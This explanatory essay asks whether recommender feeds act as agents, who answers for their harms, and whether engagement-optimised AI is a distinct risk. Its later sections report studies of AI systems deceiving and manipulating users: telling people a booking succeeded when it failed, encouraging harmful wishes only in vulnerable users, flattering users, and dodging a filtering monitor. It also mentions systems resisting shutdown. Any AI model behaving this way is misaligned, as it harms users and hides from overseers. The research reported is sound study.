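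In the philosopher Donald Davidson's classic account, a person acts for a reason when a desire, together with a belief about how to satisfy it, causes the action (*Actions, Reasons, and Causes*, 1963). He added in *Agency* (1971) that a person is the agent of an event if they did it intentionally under at least one description. Suppose somebody flips a switch, which lights the room and alerts a burglar outside. Davidson counts this as one action with several descriptions. The person intended to flip the switch, so alerting the burglar is also something they did, although they didn't know the burglar was there. If someone else had shoved the person's arm against the switch, the person would not have acted, because the event would not have been intentional on their part under any description.

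On Davidson's account, a feed never acts, because its ranking model has no beliefs. *Thought and Talk* (1975) argues that a creature can have beliefs only if it has the concept of belief, including the idea that a belief can be mistaken, and that this requires language. Training reduces a ranking model's errors, but the model has no concept of a mistake. Davidson would therefore not have accepted a defense of feed agency that finds a reason for action in the ranking formula by treating the weight on clicks as a desire and the predicted probability of a click as a belief, which together cause the ranking.

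The same argument would imply that dogs have no beliefs. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil object to a similar account, which requires intent based on beliefs and desires, because it excludes most animals. Their lower threshold, which cats can meet, requires that an agent's actions and goals both depend partly on what it has learned and achieved as an individual. A feed with a retraining loop seems to meet this condition for actions but not for goals. Its rankings depend on the results of earlier rankings, but its goal stays the same until somebody changes the weights.

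### Individuality, asymmetry and norms

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) starts from living things rather than human reasons. *A Systematic Approach to Autonomous Agents* (Dodig-Crnkovic and Burgin, 2024) lists the earlier paper's three conditions for agency, which a bacterium meets and a feed mostly doesn't.

- Individuality: the system must define itself as distinct from its surroundings. A bacterium builds and repairs its own membrane. Engineers decide where a recommender begins and ends, and the company pays for the servers that keep it running.
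- Interactional asymmetry: the system must be an active source of what happens between it and its environment. A bacterium swims, while a speck of dust in the same water only drifts. A feed partly meets this condition. It chooses what to show, but the user decides when to open and close the app, unless notifications prompt the visit.
- Normativity: the system must regulate its activity by norms, which on this account have to be its own. Swimming towards food is right for a bacterium because its survival depends on it. A feed's norm is the weighted score, which staff wrote. If engagement collapses, the company suffers, but nothing has gone wrong for the ranker, which would run just as well with every weight reversed.

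| | Acts for reasons (Davidson) | Individuality | Asymmetry | Norms of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Feed recommender | No | No | Partly | No |
| Coding agent | Disputed | No | Yes, during a task | No |
| Company that runs the feed | Yes, if groups can have reasons | Arguably | Yes | Arguably |

The coding agent uses language and can state reasons, but it is a disputed case for Davidson because people disagree about whether it believes what it writes. The company fits the description of an agent better than any of the software does. It decides whom to employ and what to own, and it can go bankrupt, so it can fail by a standard that matters to its own survival.

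### Whether these conditions bear on danger

Functionalists, who define mental states such as beliefs by what those states do, can accept all of this and still call it irrelevant to safety. Davidson's condition identifies who can give reasons and so who might deserve blame. Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions distinguish living things, and anything organised like them, from ordinary machines. Suppose two feeds always show the same posts to the same users, but only one has beliefs and norms of its own. Their effects on users' sleep, mood and opinions would be identical.

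Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's reason for wanting a threshold fits this reply. They argue that people rely on machines, but can trust something they recognise as an agent and give it responsibilities. A system with only some agent-like qualities would still need fail-safes, so failing their test is not evidence that a system is safe.

The functionalist reply is a little too strong, however, because two systems that behave alike today may behave differently in new situations. A bacterium moves away from threats. If a recommender has no stake in its own survival, engineers have less reason to expect it to resist when they change its weights or switch it off, although a system that plans well enough might protect even a goal that people gave it. The demanding conditions are therefore somewhat relevant to whether people could lose control of a system, but not to the harm a feed might do while working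 as designed.

### The company as a group agent

The argument about companies doesn't need a demanding theory of agency. Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), define an agent as a system that has representations of how things are and motivations about how they should be, and acts on both. An organisation can meet this definition through its procedures for gathering evidence, adopting goals and assigning work.

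List and Pettit also argue that a group's view can differ from the view most of its members hold. Suppose three executives have agreed to launch a new ranking model only if it both raises engagement and is safe for users.

| | Raises engagement? | Safe for users? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Executive B | Yes | No | No |
| Executive C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

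Most executives accept each condition but most reject the launch, so the majority answers are inconsistent. If the company votes on the conditions and follows the result, it will decide to launch a model that two of its three executives oppose.

List and Pettit argue that an agent is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge the options, and controls which one it takes. A company that sets the weights in a feed's ranking algorithm can meet all three conditions. It can commission research on whether a change harms teenagers, discuss the findings and cancel the change. The algorithm fails the second condition, however well it optimises, because it cannot judge whether harming teenagers is wrong.

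Scholars of technology add that talk of software agency can hide these choices. Tarleton Gillespie, in the Culture Digitally essay *Algorithm*, argues that a company can deflect criticism by blaming "the algorithm", as if a neutral procedure had produced an unwelcome result. An August 2026 article on AIhub similarly argues that describing an AI agent's functional independence as moral agency creates "a linguistic mechanism for deflecting responsibility".

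These arguments show that the company is an agent, but they don't rule out the software being one too. List and Pettit's first example of an agent is a simple robot that finds cylinders lying on their sides and sets them upright. List later argued in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that some AI systems can be agents in much the same way as organisations. A company and its employees can all be agents at once, and so could a company and its feed. Anyone who wants to exclude the feed needs a more demanding condition for agency, such as Davidson's.

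### When the optimiser finds something nobody intended

Treating the company as the only agent also makes a feed harder to predict, because staff may neither intend nor foresee what the feed promotes. Suppose a company gives replies a high weight because it wants friends to talk to each other. If insults attract more replies than holiday photographs, the feed will promote insults. Somebody could predict this from the weights and the data, but the company's goal alone would lead them to expect more friendly conversation.

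Something like this happened at Facebook, according to a 2021 investigation by the Wall Street Journal. In 2018 the company changed its feed to encourage interaction between friends and family, and its own researchers later warned that the change was rewarding outrage. The newspaper reported that the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, resisted some proposed fixes because he worried they would reduce engagement.

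Davidson's burglar example suggests that when staff intentionally raised the weight on replies, they also promoted outrage, even before they knew about it. This description has limits, because users wrote the angry posts and other users chose to answer them. But the software isn't the agent just because nobody intended the result. Lack of foresight matters more for blame. The company may not have expected the effect at first, but after the warnings it was choosing whether to let a known effect continue.

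The company's goal and the feed's behaviour are therefore different things to study. Meeting minutes can show what executives wanted and knew, but finding out what the feed does requires experiments or logs.

### Whose expression is a ranked feed?

US courts have had to decide whether a ranked feed is the company's own expression, and platforms have reasons to argue both ways. The First Amendment limits the government's power to regulate speech, so a platform facing regulation has reason to call the feed its own. When users sue, the platform has reason to call the feed other people's speech, because Section 230, a 1996 law, protects online services from liability for information that somebody else provides.

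The U.S. Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) concerned Texas and Florida laws that restricted how large platforms moderate posts. The majority compared Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage to a newspaper's opinion page and a parade, whose editors and organisers choose which of other people's messages to include. Users write the posts, but "the larger offering is the platform's". The majority based this on human choices, namely the companies' written standards about unwelcome content and the algorithms they build to apply them. In one quarter of 2021, Facebook removed more than 25 million pieces of hate speech from its feed. The majority said in a footnote that it was not addressing feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online". The court returned both cases to the lower courts, which had not examined everything the two laws covered.

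Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority but wrote separately, partly to explain why the type of algorithm might matter. She considered three situations:

- People decide to remove posts that promote a certain candidate, and they create an algorithm to find and delete them. The First Amendment protects this choice even if the algorithm does most of the deleting.
- An algorithm shows each user whatever it predicts that user will like. Here the constitutional answer might be different.
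- A platform's owners ask an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leave it to determine which posts those are. Barrett asked whether any human being had then made an expressive choice.

Barrett wrote that technology may "attenuate the connection" between what a platform does and people's right to decide which ideas deserve expression. If the connection is too weak, it may be that nobody has expressed anything. She did not suggest that the software might be the speaker instead. Critics of her opinion include Barthold, who calls it "surprisingly influential" in *Barrett's Moody Concurrence*, a podcast episode from the think tank TechFreedom, and argues that the First Amendment does protect algorithms and AI.

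A federal appeals court soon applied *Moody* to Section 230. Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson had died after imitating a dangerous "challenge" video that TikTok's algorithm recommended to her, and her mother sued. In *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc*, Judge Shwartz (2024), writing for the court, reasoned that if curating a feed is a platform's own speech under the First Amendment, it is also the platform's own speech under Section 230. Section 230 therefore did not block claims about the recommendation. The ruling allowed the case to continue without deciding whether TikTok was liable.

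Shwartz acknowledged limits to this reasoning. TikTok had conceded that the algorithm described in the complaint was like those in *Moody*, so the court did not have to consider other kinds. The answer might also have been different if the girl had found the video by searching for it. Several other appeals courts had earlier ruled the opposite way on recommendations. Judge Paul Matey, who dissented in part, would have protected TikTok from liability for hosting the videos, but not for distributing and recommending videos it knew could be harmful.

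Critics object to drawing conclusions about Section 230 from the First Amendment. Truth on the Market's *Between a TikTok and a Hard Place* (2024) points out that the phrase "first-party speech" does not appear in the *Moody* majority opinion or concurrences, and that a feed can be an "expressive product" under the First Amendment without being the platform's own speech under Section 230. McBrien's *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning* (2024) agrees with the result but not with the court's reasoning.

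In August 2026 Edward Davila, a federal judge in California, ruled on the kind of feed that *Moody* had set aside. Google, Meta and TikTok wanted him to block a state law restricting personalised feeds for minors. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he refused because he thought their First Amendment challenge was unlikely to succeed. He wrote that a personalised feed is "merely a mirror" of users' perceived interests. A platform promotes cat videos because an algorithm predicts that a user will watch them, not because its board thinks cats are good.

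| Opinion | What the feed is | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| *Moody*, majority | The platform's expression, where its content standards shape the feed | First Amendment protection |
| *Moody*, Barrett | Depends on how closely the results follow human choices | Protection may be weaker for some algorithms |
| *Anderson*, majority | TikTok's own speech | Section 230 does not block the claims |
| *Anderson*, Matey | Knowing distribution and recommendation | No Section 230 protection for that conduct |
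| Davila | A mirror of users' interests | The challenge to the California law will probably fail |

Davila's cat example supports the view that a company needn't choose, or even care about, what its optimiser shows. But the word "mirror" leaves out the weights, which can change the order of posts for the same user. The weights reflect a company's judgement about which responses are valuable, though not which messages are, so a six-step feed falls between Barrett's first two situations. Masnick (2026), in *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment*, makes a different criticism of the ruling, which is that it protects a platform's decision to block speech but not its decision to recommend it.

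The California ruling also creates a problem for people who want to sue over feeds. If ranking by predicted engagement isn't the company's expression, then *Anderson*'s argument for removing Section 230 protection doesn't apply. Matey's argument would still apply, because it depends on what the company knew.

Higher courts could still change this. Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* describes a second refusal to block the California law. MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026) reports that the three companies took their case to an appeals court in September. In the separate lawsuits over addictive design, Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins* reports that an appeals court held only that Section 230 can be a defence to liability but doesn't prevent a suit.

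### Who acted and who answers

Much of the dispute comes from combining the question of who acted with the question of who is responsible. The actor is whatever selected a post, and identifying it involves working out what would have changed the selection. The responsible party is whoever must explain the result, pay for the damage or fix the system. The two can differ, as when a dog bites a visitor and its owner is held responsible.

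People don't keep these questions apart very well. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told about 160 people a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts to make money. They varied who had chosen the goal and the means, and participants rated the AI and its user from 0 to 100.

| Who chose what | AI as cause | User as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for user |
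|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose goal and means | 62.2 | 82.0 | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| User chose goal, AI chose means | 79.5 | 50.9 | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| AI chose goal and means | 78.1 | 48.0 | 73.2 | 49.4 |

Once the AI chose the means, participants saw it as the main cause and blamed it more than the user. A feed resembles the middle row, since the company sets the objective and the system picks the posts. In another version, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the story. Participants rated the developer as highly causal despite its distance from the harm, which lowered their ratings of the user but not of the AI. A platform both builds its feed and sets the goal, so it combines the roles of developer and user. The story is too different from a feed for the numbers to apply, but the results suggest that calling a feed an agent could shift some blame onto software that can't pay compensation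 or change its own weights.

UK regulators hold that an AI agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it. The competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators, which work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), took this position in a joint statement on 30 October 2026. The statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), explains how existing law applies to personal AI agents. A&O Shearman's *DRCF paper on the future of agentic AI* reports that an earlier paper from the forum took the same position. In November the regulators wrote to ministers about what they expect from firms that launch such products, in a letter published by the DRCF (2026).

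The statement is about personal agents, but the principle doesn't depend on the type of system. If a shopping agent's autonomy doesn't excuse the company behind it, calling a feed an agent shouldn't excuse the company behind the feed. Critics of platforms can therefore hold companies responsible without denying that feeds are agents.

A breach can be hard to prove even when the duty stays with the company. The law firm Wiggin quotes the forum's warning that greater autonomy and a lack of transparency "may make it harder to establish responsibility". *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) argues that gaps in liability for AI agents remain, especially for the developers of the underlying models. With a feed, the developer and the deployer are usually the same company, so there is less doubt about whom to sue. The difficulty is showing that the ranking, rather than a search or a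 friend's message, put a particular video in front of a particular person. The records that would show this are in the company's own logs.

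## Three views on whether recommenders are a distinct AI risk

People who hold a company responsible for its feed can still disagree about what kind of problem the feed is. Some researchers regard recommenders tuned for engagement as an early case of AI working against its own users, and think this risk deserves its own category. Others see a problem of media, product design and business models, and think calling it an "AI risk" doesn't clarify it. A third group accepts the label but would widen the category to include every system that developers train on people's reactions, including chatbots.

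### Yes: a recommender gains from changing its users

Stuart Russell, co-author of the textbook that gives the broadest definition of an agent, made the best-known argument for a distinct risk in *Human Compatible* (2019). *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces the passage. Its premises are roughly these:

1. Companies typically design feeds to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what the feed shows.
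2. A feed can raise that probability by choosing items to suit the user, or by changing the user to suit the items.
3. A more predictable user clicks more, because the feed wastes fewer places on the wrong items. People with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable.
4. A system that learns from reward learns to alter its surroundings when that raises the reward, and a feed's surroundings include the user's mind.

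Russell concludes that feeds have pushed people towards extremes without anyone intending it. He blames them for a resurgence of fascism, among other things, and asks what a really intelligent algorithm could do.

A feed can gain clicks by making a user's preferences more predictable, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a user wants politics on half of all evenings and sport on the other half, and the feed can't predict which. Whatever it puts first, the user clicks half the time. If the user came to want politics on nine evenings in ten, the feed would get a click 90% of the time with no improvement in its model. Suppose this change takes 20 evenings of one-sided posts, during which the click rate drops to 30%. The feed loses 0.2 × 20 = 4 clicks and then gains 0.4 clicks an evening, so it recovers the loss in 10 more evenings. A learner that counts rewards over several months would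 favour changing the user's preferences, but a myopic learner would not.

The fourth premise is the doubtful one. The forum post accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell describes, but questions whether existing systems do. Changing people is hard, and the benefit of doing so could be too small to detect amid random variation and the much larger benefit of showing people what they already like. The post also distinguishes changing what people want from telling them about something new. Someone who discovers a channel may watch more of its videos without any change in taste. One response to the post notes that Facebook had experimented with deep reinforcement learning to adjust its notifications, which suggests some planning ahead, although a method that doesn't plan ahead might have worked as well.

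A feed full of extreme posts doesn't show that a recommender has learned to make people predictable. Extreme posts may attract clicks immediately, in which case training would favour them even if nobody's views ever changed.

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, states the worry more generally. Under what he calls the standard model of AI, people give a machine a fixed objective to pursue. This goes wrong when the machine is highly competent and the objective leaves out something people care about. Because human preferences change with experience, a machine might also gradually mould them into ones that are easier to satisfy, much as propaganda does. Russell would instead build machines that are uncertain about what people want and treat human behaviour as evidence about it. A feed built this way would use clicks as clues to what the user values rather than try to maximise them.

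In this general form, the argument makes recommenders an AI risk but hardly a separate one, since any machine with a fixed and incomplete objective has the same flaw. Feeds stand out mainly because they are already in use and act on what people see and think. Vendrov and Nixon, in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, take that as reason enough to work on recommenders specifically. They suggest machine-learning methods that use higher-quality human feedback, interfaces that let people express their preferences more fully, and stronger incentives for companies to adopt both. But recommenders form their own class only if they have some feature that other AI systems lack.

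### Crook's argument from agential profiles

For Crook, that feature is a mismatch between what a recommender can do and what it looks like. Crook starts from eight dimensions of agency, condensed from work in philosophy, biology, psychology, social science and AI. The scores on these dimensions are rough estimates for Crook's main example, a video recommender rewarded for watch time.

| Dimension | Meaning | Score | Reason |
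|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Reliably brings about certain outcomes in varied conditions | High | Training fits every action to one measurable objective |
| Structural coherence | Its parts work together | High | Training adjusts the whole network at once |
| Learning | Experience changes its behaviour | Fairly high | It models complex tastes, but needs more data than an animal and can't switch tasks |
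| Flexibility | It behaves differently in different contexts | Moderate to high | It handles a huge, changing stock of items, but can't invent new kinds of action |
| Autonomy | It starts actions without outside prompting | Low to moderate | It runs unsupervised, but acts only when a user prompts it |
| Temporal coherence | It coordinates earlier and later actions | Low to moderate | It can plan sequences, but lies dormant between prompts |
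| Reflexivity | It reflects on its own goals and reasons | Very low | It has no machinery for this |
| Embodiment | It has a physical body in an environment | Very low | It has no body to move or maintain |

The low score for autonomy is consistent with the 4 out of 5 that a feed earns on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels, because Crook's scale measures whether a system starts anything by itself, while theirs measures how much it does without approval.

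According to the psychological research that Crook cites, people recognise agents automatically, from some combination of a body, self-propelled movement, visible pursuit of a goal and consistent behaviour over time. Crook uses "negotiating" an agent to mean continuing to achieve your own goals while dealing with it. A runner who meets a growling dog recognises an agent at once and may take another route. But some of what makes an agent hard to negotiate isn't visible, such as how quickly it learns and how flexibly it pursues its goal. A recommender has plenty of these hidden capacities but few of the visible cues, so people use it without the caution they would show towards the dog, and habits form more easily when people aren't watching their own behaviour.

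Goal-directedness complicates this step because it helps people recognise agents, and recommenders are highly goal-directed. The argument works only if users don't perceive the goal. That is plausible, since users see posts, not watch-time figures. Someone who complains that "the algorithm" wants to keep them scrolling has noticed a goal in one sense, but Crook is concerned with automatic recognition, which an opinion about technology might not trigger.

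An unrecognised agent is dangerous only if it works against the user, so Crook defines when a system is adversarial. System A is adversarial towards B if A behaves as if it were maximising a measure "whose value depends on B's behaviour being contrary to B's higher-order goals". Higher-order goals are those that people choose on reflection and pursue over time, such as health or a career. Doing x is contrary to a goal y if some reasonable alternative x′ would have made y more likely:

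P(y | x) < P(y | x′)

If a student has a 60% chance of passing an exam after an evening of videos and a 75% chance after an evening of study, watching the videos is contrary to the goal of passing. The definition covers only behaviour, so the feed doesn't have to represent the exam or aim at failure. Without the idea of higher-order goals, Crook would have to count whatever people freely choose as what they want, and nobody could act against their own interests.

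Watch time doesn't depend on thwarting users, since it rises just as much when they watch a lecture they had planned to watch. A feed is adversarial in Crook's sense only towards people who would, on reflection, reject their extra viewing, and perhaps only for some of their viewing. The definition also applies well beyond AI, since it makes a bakery that maximises cake sales adversarial towards customers who are trying to eat less sugar.

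Crook narrows the claim with four conditions. If an AI system and a harmed user meet all of them, the system's profile helps to explain the harm.

1. The user suffers harm from acting against their higher-order goals while using the system. Crook cites people who report spending more time on platforms than they would like, and a correlation between excessive use and poor mental health.
2. The system is adversarial towards that user. Platforms that live on advertising need attention, and their systems behave as though they maximise something correlated with time spent.
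3. The harm depends on the system's agential capacities, so that a system without them would have done less damage. Crook cites one study linking recommenders to excessive use of video sites and another linking personalisation to addictive use of social media.
4. The harm depends on the user's failure to recognise the system as an agent. A user who had recognised it would have suffered less.

Work at Stanford is relevant to the first two views. In Myers's *Your For You Algorithm Disagrees with You*, the researcher Bernstein says that science can now measure the gap between what people value and what algorithms amplify. Such a gap shows that a feed misses what its users care about, but it takes studies of wellbeing to establish that this harms them.

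The evidence for the third condition has a simpler explanation. Good recommendations save people the effort of searching, and people tend to watch more when it takes less effort. Crook, however, considers goal-directedness, flexibility and learned strategies the most plausible cause. Comparing a learned feed with an equally convenient one that doesn't learn would test Crook's view.

Crook calls the fourth condition the most contentious. Its support comes from experiments in which people responded differently to a system depending on how researchers described it, which Crook admits is "merely suggestive evidence". The experiments dealt with system failures and automated decisions, not the habits people form around feeds. Researchers could test the condition more directly by telling some users, while they scroll, that a system is trying to extend their visit, and measuring whether they then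 use the app more deliberately. Crook proposes such notices as a possible remedy if further research supports the theory.

The result matters because only the fourth condition makes the whole profile relevant. If notices changed nothing, a recommender might still harm people by being effective, but its lack of a body and initiative would not help explain the harm, and the risk would look much like the one Russell describes.

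Crook expects the argument to hold even if readers disagree about the eight dimensions, or about whether people are born able to recognise agents or learn to do so. Crook also accepts that explanations based on psychology, social pressure and interface design can be true at the same time. People who reject the label "AI risk" think such explanations account for most of what needs explaining.

### No: the problem is media, design and business models

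Much of the evidence for this position comes from *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. It treats platforms as complex systems whose effects emerge from the interaction of ranking, interface design, company policy, users and creators. Narayanan argues that both sides of the debate over YouTube's "rabbit holes" of ever narrower content describe one part of an interaction, whether they say that the algorithm pushes users into them or that users go there naturally.

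Recommenders are also poor at predicting what individual users will engage with. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts, and even on TikTok the figure is only a little over 5%. Narayanan explains that people "are just not that predictable", though the systems are accurate in the aggregate, finding posts that will appeal to many people or to a particular niche. This makes it harder to believe that feeds precisely reshape individuals. It doesn't refute Russell, however, because making users more predictable would improve a feed's results most when they are unpredictable to begin with.

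Some familiar problems don't require a learned ranking. Before Twitter introduced a ranked feed in 2016, users saw posts and shares from the accounts they followed in almost purely chronological order. Posts still went viral because people shared them. Other problems come from the interface. TikTok has users swipe instead of choosing a video, so the system learns from quick, automatic reactions. Facebook found that sending more notifications increased engagement at first but reduced it over a year.

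The best case for blaming the business comes from an experiment at Facebook. In early 2021 the company surveyed users about which posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and trained models to predict the answers. The first successful model suppressed objectionable posts, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook deployed a weaker version. Its engineers knew how to reduce the problem further, but the company limited how much engagement it would give up to do so. Edelson makes the general point in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, comparing feeds to cars because the safest design of either isn't always the most profitable.

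Other critics start from free speech. R Street Institute's *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms*, a think-tank paper, treats a feed as content curation and warns that too much regulation would invite government control over the flow of information. Anyone who shares that concern has a reason to resist the term "AI risk", because it could make control over what people read look like a technical safety measure.

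The combined argument is that companies choose the objective, that design and human behaviour produce much of the harm, and that the remedies are those for any unsafe product or powerful publisher, so calling a feed an AI risk adds nothing. Narayanan does not go that far. In the AI Snake Oil newsletter post *What is algorithmic amplification and why should we care?*, he says that recommendation algorithms are probably the type of AI that most shapes people's online experience. He criticises optimising for engagement, not ranking itself. Instagram users were already missing 70% of the posts in their feeds by 2016, so a large platform needs some way to choose what to show.

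Narayanan's account of Facebook's ranking weights also contains some of the best evidence for the opposing view. Under the 2018 formula that ended up rewarding outrage, a reshare counted 30 times as much as a like. In 2020 Facebook cut the reshare weight to 1.5 but left the weight on comments high. Narayanan thinks this change may have backfired too, because divisive posts also attract comments. He concludes that engineers have very little control over the effects of their algorithms. Advertising systems get so few clicks that they count a picture of toenail fungus as a success if one person in a thousand clicks on it out of morbid curiosity.

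A newspaper editor who wants less outrage can drop a column, but Facebook's staff had to guess which number to change. Profit explains why they used engagement as the measure, but not why the results surprised them. The idea of an optimiser pursuing an imperfect measure explains the surprise. Supporters of the design view can answer that complex systems surprise people even without AI. For example, adding a road to a city can slow its traffic. The design view is persuasive about who can fix feeds, but less persuasive in claiming that AI research has nothing to contribute.

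### Yes, but the class includes every system trained on reactions

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2024) observe that many algorithms, not just those behind feeds, predict an imperfect measure of what their makers want. A recommender predicts clicks because its makers hope to identify preferences, but people click mindlessly. Software that automates a radiologist's work predicts quick diagnoses because its makers hope to capture considered judgement, but experts get tired.

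The problem in chatbots most closely resembles the one in feeds. Developers commonly train a language model with a reward based on human judgements of its replies, which may come from paid annotators or from users pressing thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Because people tend to like agreement, this training can produce sycophancy, in which a model flatters users or agrees with them at the expense of accuracy.

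Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, let a small language model that already had safety training talk to simulated users who rated its replies. They then trained the model on the ratings and repeated the cycle. The four settings they tested led to different kinds of bad behaviour. They point out that recommender developers also train their systems either on real users in repeated rounds or on simulated users.

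| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the dangers |
| Politics | Reveals an opinion in the question | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

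At first all the simulated users rewarded such replies. In a second version of the therapy setting, only 2% did, and their descriptions suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The model learned to identify this minority and encourage their harmful wishes while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. Ordinary testing could easily miss this. A tester who looked at 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable users, since 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

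The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried worked poorly. Harmful behaviour persisted even when safety examples made up to 75% of the training data. Filtering out bad conversations with a second model helped in some settings, but in the booking setting it replaced open lies with subtler attempts to discourage the user.

Language models simulated all the users in the study. Williams and colleagues concede that the advice setting is unrealistic. Their results show what training on approval can produce if some users reward harmful replies, but not how many real users do.

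The therapy conversations lasted only one exchange. The model gained by exploiting weaknesses that users already had and, unlike the recommenders in Russell's argument, didn't have to make anyone more predictable over weeks. Training over as many as 10 steps was unstable and didn't significantly increase harm. So a myopic learner can manipulate people, and the case for the wider class doesn't depend on long-term changes in preferences.

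#### What happened with real users

A public example came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI rolled out the update from 24 to 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April, and began restoring the earlier version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

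The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Before launch, the new version did well in the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and trusted the favourable numbers. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, conceded that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so it is unclear from this episode how much the thumbs data contributed.

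A Meta experiment isolates the effect better. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight they gave to predicted "Love" reactions, hearts users can attach to a reply. The researchers say they were inspired by how recommenders use clicks and likes. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

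| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Only about 0.1% of replies receive a heart, so the largest gain is from roughly 1,000 to 1,280 hearts per million replies. The gain came from the model becoming more cheerful and saying goodbye for no reason. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to receive one. In some conversations the most heavily optimised version said goodbye at every turn.

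The system clearly gamed human reactions, but it did so by ending conversations, which is nearly the opposite of encouraging compulsive use. The kind of harm depends on which reaction developers reward. Han and colleagues name retention (whether users keep coming back) as a signal for future work, and using it would make chatbots much more like feeds.

Flattery would probably do well on that measure too. Cheng and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), found that people who had consulted a sycophantic model about a conflict were less willing to repair it than a comparison group. They also trusted the model more, thought its answers were better and said they were more likely to use it again.

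Evidence from ordinary use points the same way. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that a chat could distort a user's beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their values. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common severe problem, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of user-rated chats, those with moderate or severe potential for these effects received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. They note that the higher ratings might reflect a lasting wish to defer to the model, and not just a short-term preference that people would later regret.

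More extreme cases show what prolonged agreement can look like. In the logs examined in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), 37.5% of the chatbots' messages ascribed grand significance to the user. We can't tell from logs of people in delusional spirals how common this is among everyone else. Longer experiments are also less conclusive than these cases. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) describes a four-week randomised study by Fang and colleagues that found no significant effect of the assigned conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it, but this may be because lonely people use chatbots more.

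#### How wide the class should be

Chatbots are also a problem for Crook's fourth condition. They give people many more cues of agency than a feed does, because they converse, use names and express feelings. If recognising an agent makes people careful, chatbots should be easier to handle. Yet *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) lists agreeableness (13 cases) and emotional manipulation through human-like design (11 cases) among the features that sustain compulsive use. Crook could reply that these users recognised an agent but misjudged it, since the theory already treats overestimating agency as a separate danger. The condition would then have to cover both underestimating and overestimating agency, which would make it harder to test because almost any mistaken belief about a system could satisfy it.

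It is also unclear where the wider class should end. Software that learns from tired radiologists is trained on an imperfect measure, but it gains nothing by influencing them. A better definition might cover only systems whose reward comes from the reactions of the people they act on. This would include engagement-tuned feeds and chatbots trained on users' ratings, but not the radiology software. Chatbots trained only on the judgements of paid annotators would be less central cases. Williams and colleagues point out that such a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can learn what pleases annotators in general but can't target one person's weaknesses. A feed, by contrast, uses each user's own history.

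### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to three questions. The first is whether recommenders learn to change their users or only find what users already respond to. Russell's argument about feeds depends on recommenders learning to change users. The design view fits better with their only finding what users already respond to. The case for a wider class is compatible with either, because a system can exploit a weakness without creating it. Simulations of preference shift and evidence about how far ahead commercial feeds plan are both relevant to this question.

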